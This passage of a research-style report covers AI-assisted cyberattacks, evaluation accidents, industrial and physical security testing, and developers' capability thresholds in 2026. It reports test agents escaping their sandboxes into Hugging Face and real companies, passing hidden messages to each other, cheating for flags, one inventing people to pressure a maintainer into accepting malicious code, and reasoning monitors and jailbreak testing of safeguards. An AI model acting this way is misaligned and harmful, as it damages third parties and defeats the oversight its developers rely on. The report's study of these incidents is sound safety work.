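In May 2026, Google stopped hackers who were using AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw (O'Brien, 2026, *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*). Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* describes this as the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit that AI had developed.

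Even so, Martin (2026) wrote on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing security updates. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

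The NCSC links the rise to agent software originally built for authorised security testing. Attackers combine it with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But attackers can now find old weaknesses more quickly and cheaply. A forgotten login key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can turn up in minutes. The Google case is consistent with this, because it came before the period the NCSC describes and an attacker has little reason to use a zero-day where an old flaw works.

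The NCSC also says that the attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be stealthier. The attacks may seem noisy partly because defenders can only report the ones they notice. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because part of it could come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI than they did a few months earlier.

### Accidents during evaluations

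On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and reported three more break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 28 July, AISI discovered unauthorised activity in one of its tests. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google says the model did no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that a Meta model had been involved in a similar breach.

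| Who ran the test | What the models reached | Harm reported | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dozens of Hugging Face servers and parts of OpenAI's own research network | Loss of limited private data and login details | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | Three organisations, in 6 of 141,006 runs | Loss of login details, access to several hundred database rows, malicious code on 15 systems | Anthropic reviewed old test records |
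| AISI | People and projects on the open internet, in 10 of 122 runs | None found | AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic |
| Irregular, for Google | Three companies | None, according to Google | Press reports, which Google then confirmed |

The Hugging Face case is the strongest evidence of what the models can do. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out through flaws unknown to the software's maker, then used other unknown flaws at Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a benchmark on which some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

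The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for each other and used it to share discoveries and divide up the work. An internal research model did most of this, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They continued because published descriptions of the benchmark said that a grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not include this check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

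Several of OpenAI's safeguards failed or were missing. One team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

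The Anthropic and Google incidents required much less skill. In both cases, Irregular's test environments had internet access by mistake, and a fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. The models got in by basic means such as guessing weak passwords or using exposed login details. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, but this is not a success rate because the models were supposed to attack simulated targets.

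Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They responded differently to evidence that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised the target was real, and Google says Gemini did too. Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

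AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being alert. Simulated networks have no real employees to deceive, so the attempt on the maintainer is rare evidence about how a model might attack the human layer of a defence.

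Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs. This rate does not reliably predict how often it would do so elsewhere, because later agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online. Some agents also received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, though others broke the rules even with correct instructions. By October, Anthropic was describing the model's behaviour as severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

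The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe in the Hugging Face case, because the victim detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI disclosed its role.

### What evaluators changed

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models until the testers had agreed to new rules. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the rules. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should confirm beforehand that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. In prompts, testers should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none, because a false statement of that kind had contributed to the accidents. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model acts outside the permitted scope.

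AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access in hacking tests, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its test systems and now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in training or evaluation. It also paused some training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems in its tests.

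These changes make the tests safer but can also make them less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. AISI's later range tests ran without internet access, so their scores may understate what the same models could do online.

### What the public record leaves out

Successful attacks get more attention than failed ones. A company that blocks an agent at the first layer has little to announce and may never learn that the attacker was an AI. The same bias affects authorised tests, since an organisation that finds nothing has less reason to publish. Nobody can calculate a success rate without a count of failures. GTG-1002 is a partial exception, because Anthropic said roughly how many targets the group had tried.

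Many victims also stay silent, perhaps to protect their reputation or avoid legal trouble, and some don't know that they are victims. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Google's incidents took place in May but became public only in September. Underreporting makes intrusions look rarer than they are, while the shortage of reported failures makes each attempt look more likely to succeed. These biases distort different quantities, so they don't cancel out.

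The share of the work that AI did is the hardest thing to verify. Activity on a victim's network can look much the same whether a person or an agent is responsible. The AI developer can see what the attacker asked its model to do, but not what the attacker did elsewhere, and it sees nothing if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Estimates like the one for GTG-1002 are possible only when attackers use a service that somebody monitors, and they may become rarer as open models improve. This problem doesn't arise with the accidents, because the testers know that no person was directing the agents.

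### How the record compares with the ranges

The real cases confirm that models can chain steps together outside a simulation. OpenAI drew this conclusion from the Hugging Face incident, citing AISI's earlier range results for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI likewise compared the five-step attack on its own platform to the skills its ranges measure. The Hugging Face agents also broke into an organisation from outside, which The Last Ones and Zero Energy don't require.

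However, many agents pooled their work over several days in the Hugging Face incident, used a very large amount of reasoning, and could look anywhere for a way in, so it was not equivalent to one attempt on a range. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in that incident but failed every attempt on Zero Energy. A model that helps to break into one real company will not necessarily get through a particular well-designed network.

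Most of the other real break-ins resemble The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended range, more than Zero Energy. They relied on weak passwords, exposed login details and other familiar mistakes. The attacks the NCSC describes did not involve the kind of original research that AISI saw from the two Astra models. This may be because attackers can find enough easy targets, because they mostly lack access to models that strong without safeguards, or both. Their access may improve if open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The NCSC's finding that attackers exploit only old weaknesses applies to autumn 2026 and could become outdated as quickly as the test scores have.

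Real systems also provide some evidence about active defenders, which AISI's published range results lack. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the attackers had reached dozens of servers. The organisations in Anthropic's incidents noticed nothing. CISA's red team found a similarly wide gap in detection between the water utility and the government services organisation.

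Automated defence might narrow the gap, but Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argues that organisations can't yet rely on it. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works and loses little when one fails. A defending agent rarely gets such a signal, and a wrong move could shut down the business it protects, so a person has to weigh each action. If Chismon is right, even an organisation that spots an AI attacker early may respond only at human speed, while the attacker needs no approval to act.

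## Industrial control systems and the physical protection of facilities

Power stations, water plants and factories use computers to control physical processes, such as opening a valve or switching a circuit. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) that handles an organisation's email, accounts and files. An intruder in an IT network can steal data or lock people out of it, while one who controls OT may also be able to interrupt a water supply or damage machinery. A few tests have given AI models industrial systems to attack. There appears to be no public test of whether AI can defeat guards, fences or locked doors, so the evidence on physical protection comes from engineering methods decades older than today's AI.

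### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial cyber range, contains ordinary IT sections as well as operational technology. As on The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network and nobody tries to stop it. When AISI tested the first version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

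In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Because that rate covers the whole attack, the model's success rate in attempts that reached the industrial part was at least 30%. If it got through the IT sections in 5 of the 10 attempts, for example, it completed the industrial part in 3 of those 5, or 60%.

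The result shows that a model can carry an attack from office computers into industrial ones without human help, at least in a simulation. It is much weaker evidence about real plants, where operators watch the process and separate safety systems can shut it down.

The result is also seven months old. The OpenAI models that have since solved Zero Energy are much stronger attackers than Mythos Preview, so the best models could probably now do better than 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower. But Zero Energy simulates a company's IT network, so success there does not show how well those models handle industrial equipment.

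### Tests with real equipment and with attack plans

Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in Booz Allen's isolated industrial laboratory. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

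This test is better evidence than Cooling Tower that a model can affect the physical world, because machinery moved. It doesn't show that a model can cause physical damage, since a plant's own staff routinely move equipment without harming it. The models also met every objective, so the test can't show where their limits lie. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in results that worry its customers.

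The security company Frenos tested only whether AI models could plan an attack, not whether they could carry it out. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to reach particular objectives. The research included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete plan.

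| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the complete plans evenly, each model made about 250 attempts, so the gap between 90% and 32% is too large to be due to chance. The cause is harder to identify because Frenos did not name the models, and a low score could reflect refusals, missing knowledge or poor planning. Someone might get round a refusal at any time, while missing knowledge would last until a better model came out.

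A successful plan is also weaker evidence than a successful attack, because a plan can look right and still fail when the equipment doesn't behave as expected. Frenos supplied information that a real attacker would have to find. But it used fairly simple software around the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better software could have raised the models' scores.

The best open-weight model succeeded less than half as often as the top three models, which suggests that the strongest planning ability was not yet freely available in October. On AISI's IT ranges, open-weight models have caught up with closed ones within months, but nobody has published a similar series of tests for industrial systems, so it is uncertain whether the same lag applies.

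### What protects the process itself

Even an attacker who controls a plant's computers may be unable to damage the plant. Safety systems are separate devices that shut a process down when its temperature, pressure or speed leaves safe limits. Mechanical protections such as relief valves work without a computer. Operators can notice that something is wrong and, in many plants, run the process by hand. These protections exist mainly because equipment breaks and people make mistakes, but they also limit what an intruder can do.

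Lack of expertise limits attackers too. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that only a handful of intrusions reach the machinery, and that these differ mainly in whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky described many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Attackers can still cause trouble without much expertise. At one food plant, they locked the operators out of the control system, which took no knowledge of how industrial equipment communicates. Lack of expertise therefore protects plants better against lasting damage than against interruption.

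AI could weaken this protection because a model can supply knowledge that the attacker lacks. Frenos's results suggest that the best models already have much of the general knowledge needed. They may know less about a particular plant, since each has its own layout and settings, which an outsider normally has to discover. Thomas expects AI to help attackers discover these too, because an agent can study a network for as long as necessary without getting tired. But a longer study also gives defenders more time to notice the intruder.

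A failed attack that would be harmless in an office can do harm in a plant. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, which is also why operators hesitate to test and update their systems. Sabin notes that an unsuccessful attempt could disrupt an essential service. A test that counts only completed attacks may therefore understate the danger from clumsy attackers, including people who use a weak model they don't understand.

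Since attackers will sometimes get in, operators also practise running their systems during an intrusion. Locked Shields, an international cyber defence exercise in Tallinn, includes simulated power systems. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that participating countries can send 100 to 150 people each, and describes the main lesson as "how you operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack". Nearly all participants come from the military, and most don't work with industrial systems in their regular jobs, so their performance is a poor guide to how a plant's own engineers would cope. No published AI test includes operators trying to keep a plant running, although their skill may determine whether an intrusion causes a blackout or only a minor disruption.

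### Official warnings

The NCSC has issued increasingly strong warnings about AI and critical infrastructure, the systems that provide essentials such as power and water. In May 2025, it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences did not keep up. In June 2026, its head, Richard Horne, said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology in the UK's critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. In November, the NCSC said a ransomware attack on that infrastructure using AI-powered malware was highly likely by 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*.

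In British intelligence assessments, "realistic possibility" means a probability of roughly 40 to 50%, and "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%. But the three warnings concern different events, so they don't show that the NCSC doubled its estimate of any one risk. The June forecast would come true even if attackers used AI and failed. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes a somewhat stronger version of that forecast, in which attackers exploit such flaws "at scale".

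The NCSC expects AI mainly to make existing methods faster and more common. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agency thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to enhance known techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the attacks the agency has seen since September, which exploited only old weaknesses. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes the persistence of so many of these weaknesses to years of "tech on the cheap".

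Hostile states were responsible for about three-quarters of the attacks on British infrastructure, according to figures Horne gave in June. States already employ skilled attackers, so AI may add less to any one of their operations than it would to a beginner's. They could still gain a lot if it lets the same staff run many more operations. ABC News also cites a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and EU members blamed on Russia's security service. It could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people if it had succeeded. The attack is strong evidence that some states are willing to target such systems, but it doesn't show what AI adds.

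Outsiders can't fully check these forecasts because they rely partly on classified intelligence. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, belongs to a series of assessments that combine this intelligence with material from industry, universities and public sources. The NCSC may therefore know about attacks that no published test or incident report covers. It also wants organisations to spend more on security, which gives it a reason to emphasise the threat. The assessment's reasons for concern are stronger than its dates, because a forecast two years ahead depends on how fast both AI and old equipment change.

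### How engineers assess a guarded site

Many important facilities depend on fences, doors and guards as well as network security. Engineers assess this physical protection as a race between the intruder and the guards, which starts when the intruder is detected, not when the intruder arrives. The intruder must therefore be detected early enough that the time they still need, called the remaining delay, is longer than the guards' response time.

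Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, helped to develop the standard measure, which multiplies two probabilities:

*P*(effectiveness) = *P*(interruption) × *P*(neutralisation)

Interruption means that the guards reach the intruder before the intruder finishes, and neutralisation means that they then stop the intruder. If guards interrupt 90% of attempts and neutralise 80% of those they interrupt, the effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, meaning the site would defeat 72% of such attempts.

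An invented site shows where a figure of 90% for interruption might come from. Its guards need seven minutes to respond, and it has three sensors:

| Sensor | Chance of detecting the intruder | Delay remaining after detection | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 80% | 12 minutes | Yes |
| Building entrance | 50% | 9 minutes | Yes |
| Inner room | 90% | 4 minutes | No |

The inner sensor is the most reliable, but its alarm comes too late to affect the result. The intruder escapes timely detection only if both other sensors miss, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The guards therefore interrupt 90% of attempts, assuming every alarm gets through and the guards always arrive within seven minutes.

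If the owner strengthens the last barrier so that the intruder needs another four minutes to get through it, the inner alarm leaves eight minutes, which is enough. The chance that all three sensors miss falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, the chance of interruption rises to 99%, and effectiveness rises to about 79%. The stronger barrier delays the intruder long enough to make the existing inner alarm useful, even though the intruder can still get through.

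The result depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Engineers can measure how long a door resists or how often a sensor works, but they have much less data on how guards would perform in a real fight. The calculation also treats the sensors as independent, so the true figure would be lower if one fault affected several of them. The result applies to an attempt by one kind of intruder along one route. It doesn't give the chance that anyone will attack, which a full risk estimate also needs.

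The same reasoning helps interpret the cyber tests. On AISI's ranges nobody responds to an alarm, so the probability of interruption is zero by design. The ranges test whether an agent can finish and how long it takes, but not whether defenders would stop it first. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a team that noticed the intrusion at once would have protected the control network if it needed ten minutes to cut off the attacker, but not if it needed twenty. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would have left defenders more than five hours. These times can't be used to compare the models because the networks and goals differed, but they show why a defender can't rely on one response time for every system.

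### Design basis threats and force-on-force exercises

Engineers can't calculate how well a site would resist an attack without first deciding who the attackers are. In the nuclear industry, regulators describe the attackers that a site's protection must be able to defeat in a document called a design basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition includes both outsiders and insiders. The public part of the US rule covers trained and armed attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps details such as the number of attackers a plant must plan for secret.

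A design basis threat limits operators' duties and makes them comparable from one operator to another. The operator has to defeat the attackers described in it, and the government is responsible for anything stronger, such as a foreign army. RAND's operational capacity levels serve a similar purpose, but a regulator can enforce a design basis threat. A site can meet the standard and still be vulnerable to an attacker the description omits, so the regulator has to revise the description when attackers change. If AI made intruders more capable, a revision could account for that, although secrecy might prevent the public from learning what had changed.

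Force-on-force exercises test whether a site meets the standard in practice. A mock attack team tries to reach a target there while the guards try to stop it. Both sides usually use laser equipment instead of live ammunition. Controllers keep the exercise safe and decide who has been hit, while a separate shift of guards protects the site. In 2005, Congress directed the NRC to hold these exercises at American nuclear power plants at least every three years, to base them on the design basis threat as far as practicable, and to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the results. The NRC requires operators to correct serious weaknesses that the exercises reveal.

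These exercises are the nearest physical equivalent of a cyber range with active defenders. They test detection, delay and response together, and they provide evidence about neutralisation that a calculation can't. They are less realistic in other ways, because the site has to arrange extra staff and so knows roughly when the exercise will happen, nobody is in real danger, and safety rules slow people down.

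Exercises are also too rare to give a precise success rate. If a site's guards won three out of three, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 78% for 12 successes out of 12. A defeat is often more useful to the operator than a victory because it reveals something to fix.

### RAND's security levels for AI data centres

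AI developers also need physical protection, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that companies still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own machines. It predicts that they will increasingly keep weights only inside data centres, which would leave defenders fewer places to guard.

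RAND's 2024 study sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting model weights. Each level is the security needed against attackers in the matching category of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5). An organisation at SL3 should withstand an experienced criminal group or a single insider, but not a leading state's intelligence service.

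The levels combine digital and physical requirements because a thief can use either route. RAND lists 38 ways someone might steal weights, grouped into nine categories. Only 15 fall in the four categories it treats as digital cybersecurity. Seven involve physical access, and five involve people, for example through bribery or extortion. The rest concern suppliers, weaknesses specific to AI, and unusual ways of reaching data or networks.

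To decide which protections belong at each level, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only common security measures. Protection against a method is included from the first level where the matching attackers score above 1. For example, if a method scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for OC3, an organisation would need the protection from SL3 upwards. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND then adjusted the levels with the experts to account for how protections work together and to provide backups in case some failed.

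The physical requirements have weaker support than the digital ones. RAND's experts mostly agreed about digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers and the recruitment of insiders. Fewer attackers use these methods, academics study them less, and many of the best-informed people can't discuss them publicly. The experts did agree that insiders are a serious risk. RAND also thinks its ratings may be too low, because the most advanced operations often stay secret for years.

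AI agents could make some of RAND's ratings out of date. The ratings reflect what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. If an agent lets an amateur use a digital method that used to require a professional team, the protection against it belongs at a lower security level than RAND assigned. This is less likely for methods that need people on site, since a model does not supply staff or vehicles. Developers may therefore have to revise the digital requirements sooner than the physical ones. Such revisions would be difficult at the top level, where some protections depend on how the data centre is built and take years to plan.

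The size of the weights helps defenders by creating what the engineers call delay. Frontier models' weights take up terabytes, which RAND says makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. If a data centre limited outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, copying 2 terabytes would take more than two days. Even a fairly slow security team could respond in that time if it noticed the copying.

Research secrets don't have this protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same approach to algorithmic insights, the discoveries that let a developer build better models, and propose five security levels matched to the same classes of attacker. They identify 44 ways in which such insights could leak. Some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which leaves almost no time between detection and loss, so protection has to rely more on limiting who knows the secret. They describe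 the security probably needed against each class of attacker, but do not settle which insights deserve it.

### The missing test of AI against guards and barriers

No published test appears to have measured how AI affects an intruder's chances against guards, barriers or access control at a real or mock site. Governments may have run such tests in secret, since detailed results could reveal weaknesses that many sites share. Physical tests are also slower, more dangerous and harder to repeat than tests on a simulated network.

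Without such a test, analysts have the effectiveness formula, exercises with human attackers, and expert ratings like RAND's. All three are based on what people can do. An analyst can put a different number into the formula to represent an intruder with AI, but without an experiment that number is a guess. If experts revised RAND's ratings for AI, those would also be guesses, and the experts already agreed least on the physical ratings.

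Cyber tests provide partial evidence about the computers that a site's protection relies on. In these tests, models have broken into some networks, including industrial ones in a laboratory, but this does not show that a person at the fence would benefit, because guards can still see and respond to someone an electronic system has missed. Frenos's study comes closest in method, since it scored plans without carrying them out, but those plans were for attacks on industrial computers. Success in that study is poor evidence about guarded buildings, where the outcome also depends on people moving through a real place while others try to stop them.

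## How developers and governments act on the results

Some AI developers have promised to strengthen their safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Setting a threshold early lets a developer decide what it will do before it has a powerful new model ready to sell. Governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul wanted to define the point at which AI risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. But according to Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, nobody has published a universally accepted set of thresholds, so each company writes its own.

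The British government has also used test results to advise organisations on their defences. That advice is meant to help them resist attackers using any model, whereas a company's threshold applies only to the models it develops.

### How companies word their thresholds

The entries below for Anthropic, Google and Meta, and for OpenAI's High level, use the wording that Jackson and colleagues compared in January 2026. The companies may have revised their documents since then. OpenAI's definition of Critical was still essentially the same in September.

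| Threshold | What the model can do | How the wording describes the target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of whole attack from a general goal | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" for zero-days, "hardened targets" for whole attacks |
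| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not described |
| Google, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not described |
| Meta, first of three cyber outcomes | Automate the whole takeover of a company-sized network | "Best-practice-protected", for example fully patched and with multi-factor login |

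OpenAI's thresholds suit tests of an agent working alone, because they describe what the model does without human help. However, they don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a target "hardened". AISI's range Doing Life, a small network with baseline protections, might qualify as reasonably hardened. AISI left another range, The Last Ones, weakly defended, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

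Meta describes its target more concretely, so a tester could build a suitable network. AISI's Zero Energy range is already fairly close. But Meta also says that reliably solving complex capture-the-flag tasks at a professional's level would make the takeover possible. Success on such tasks may be a useful early warning, but in April Claude Mythos Preview did well on them and still usually failed to complete a whole attack.

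Anthropic's examples of what would meet its threshold include extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. AISI's range results can't show whether a model can carry out such intrusions, because the ranges had no active defenders. To apply its own threshold, Google would have to estimate how much the model helps attackers and then how much extra harm they would do, which no test of the model alone can show.

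Some companies also specify the attacker's skill and resources. Microsoft's High level covers meaningful help to people with low to medium skill, while its Critical level includes help that lets well-resourced experts use new strategies against hardened targets. The AI company Magic sets numerical conditions, one of which is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Another describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who has a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure after spending three months and $1 million on computing. These numbers make the threshold clearer, but nobody can safely check whether a model meets it by attacking a real power grid.

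Some developers had no cyber threshold in January. xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, and Nvidia and Cohere acknowledged the risk without saying what level of ability would trigger action.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first published its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It began treating a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 6 August 2026, internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, then still in development, produced results strong enough that OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

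OpenAI acted before it had determined whether Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can alert staff to interrupt risky activity. These steps mattered because a model at the Critical level could do damage before release if it took unauthorised actions or if someone stole it.

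On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Part of the evidence came from benchmarks such as ExploitBench, on which Astra had a perfect score. The rest came from Irregular's tests and from long experiments that OpenAI's security experts supervised.

For those experiments, the experts gave Astra widely used, well-protected software, including a web browser and the core of an operating system. The model had to find unknown flaws and use them to take control. It had the source code, ordinary research tools, a goal and web access, and could run up to 64 subagents (additional agents under its direction). The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. In most such research, a person keeps the agent away from dead ends. The rule against steering prevented the experts' skill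 from being mistaken for the model's.

OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

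These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected software without technical guidance. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes successes against only two hardened products and doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate. The attack on the operating system began with an account on the machine, which an outside attacker would first have to obtain. OpenAI withheld the products' names to protect their users, but this prevents outsiders from judging how well protected the products were, which even experts can misjudge, as the mistake over the browser shows.

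### Why the outside tests looked less conclusive

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets when it tested Astra on FrontierCyber, which is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's results.

| Predicted difficulty on FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. It also exploited a browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an ordinary user would still have had another layer of protection. In OpenAI's own experiment, Astra got past the sandbox too.

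Different test conditions could explain the disagreement. Irregular's environments had no public internet access, while in OpenAI's experiments Astra could search the web and used a very high reasoning setting. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". Astra did better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones, so even a specialist can only roughly predict what will resist an AI. There were also only seven Elite challenges, and if they were a random sample of similar targets, failing all seven would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%.

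OpenAI's decision was a reasonable precaution given the conflicting results. Treating a High model as Critical causes delay and inconvenience, while treating a Critical model as High could put a dangerous tool on sale with weak protection. OpenAI benefits commercially when its models look powerful, but the rating also delayed parts of Astra's development and required the company to restrict the product.

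### What the rating changed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first said the model might be Critical. It could do so despite the rating because the framework allows a company to release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders made the decision based on an internal report. OpenAI published only a summary of that report.

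The safeguards are also layered. The model refuses forbidden requests, separate classifiers look for dangerous content, and a second model reviews what they flag and can block the answer. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse. It tries to look at whole operations because an attacker might split a forbidden project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts.

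Four outside companies tried to get round these protections and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had the advantage of access to the model's private reasoning, found new ways to make the model help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. But OpenAI says that some broadly reusable methods probably exist for any model of this kind, so the outside companies' failure to find one is only modestly reassuring.

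Defenders need some of the same abilities as attackers, for example to prove that a flaw is dangerous before they spend time repairing it. OpenAI therefore gives vetted security workers broader access through a programme called Daybreak. It began with a small group of testers and planned to let in more organisations and individuals in stages. OpenAI measured how much one form of this access, Daybreak Blue, changes what Astra will do:

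| Type of request | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a flaw can be exploited | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate attacks to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The difference shows that the limits depend heavily on deciding whom to trust. Someone who took over a vetted person's account could get much more help than an ordinary user, so individuals must turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue still has limits. On a separate test covering a wider range of cyber requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%. In November, OpenAI added a specialised model to the programme. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set.

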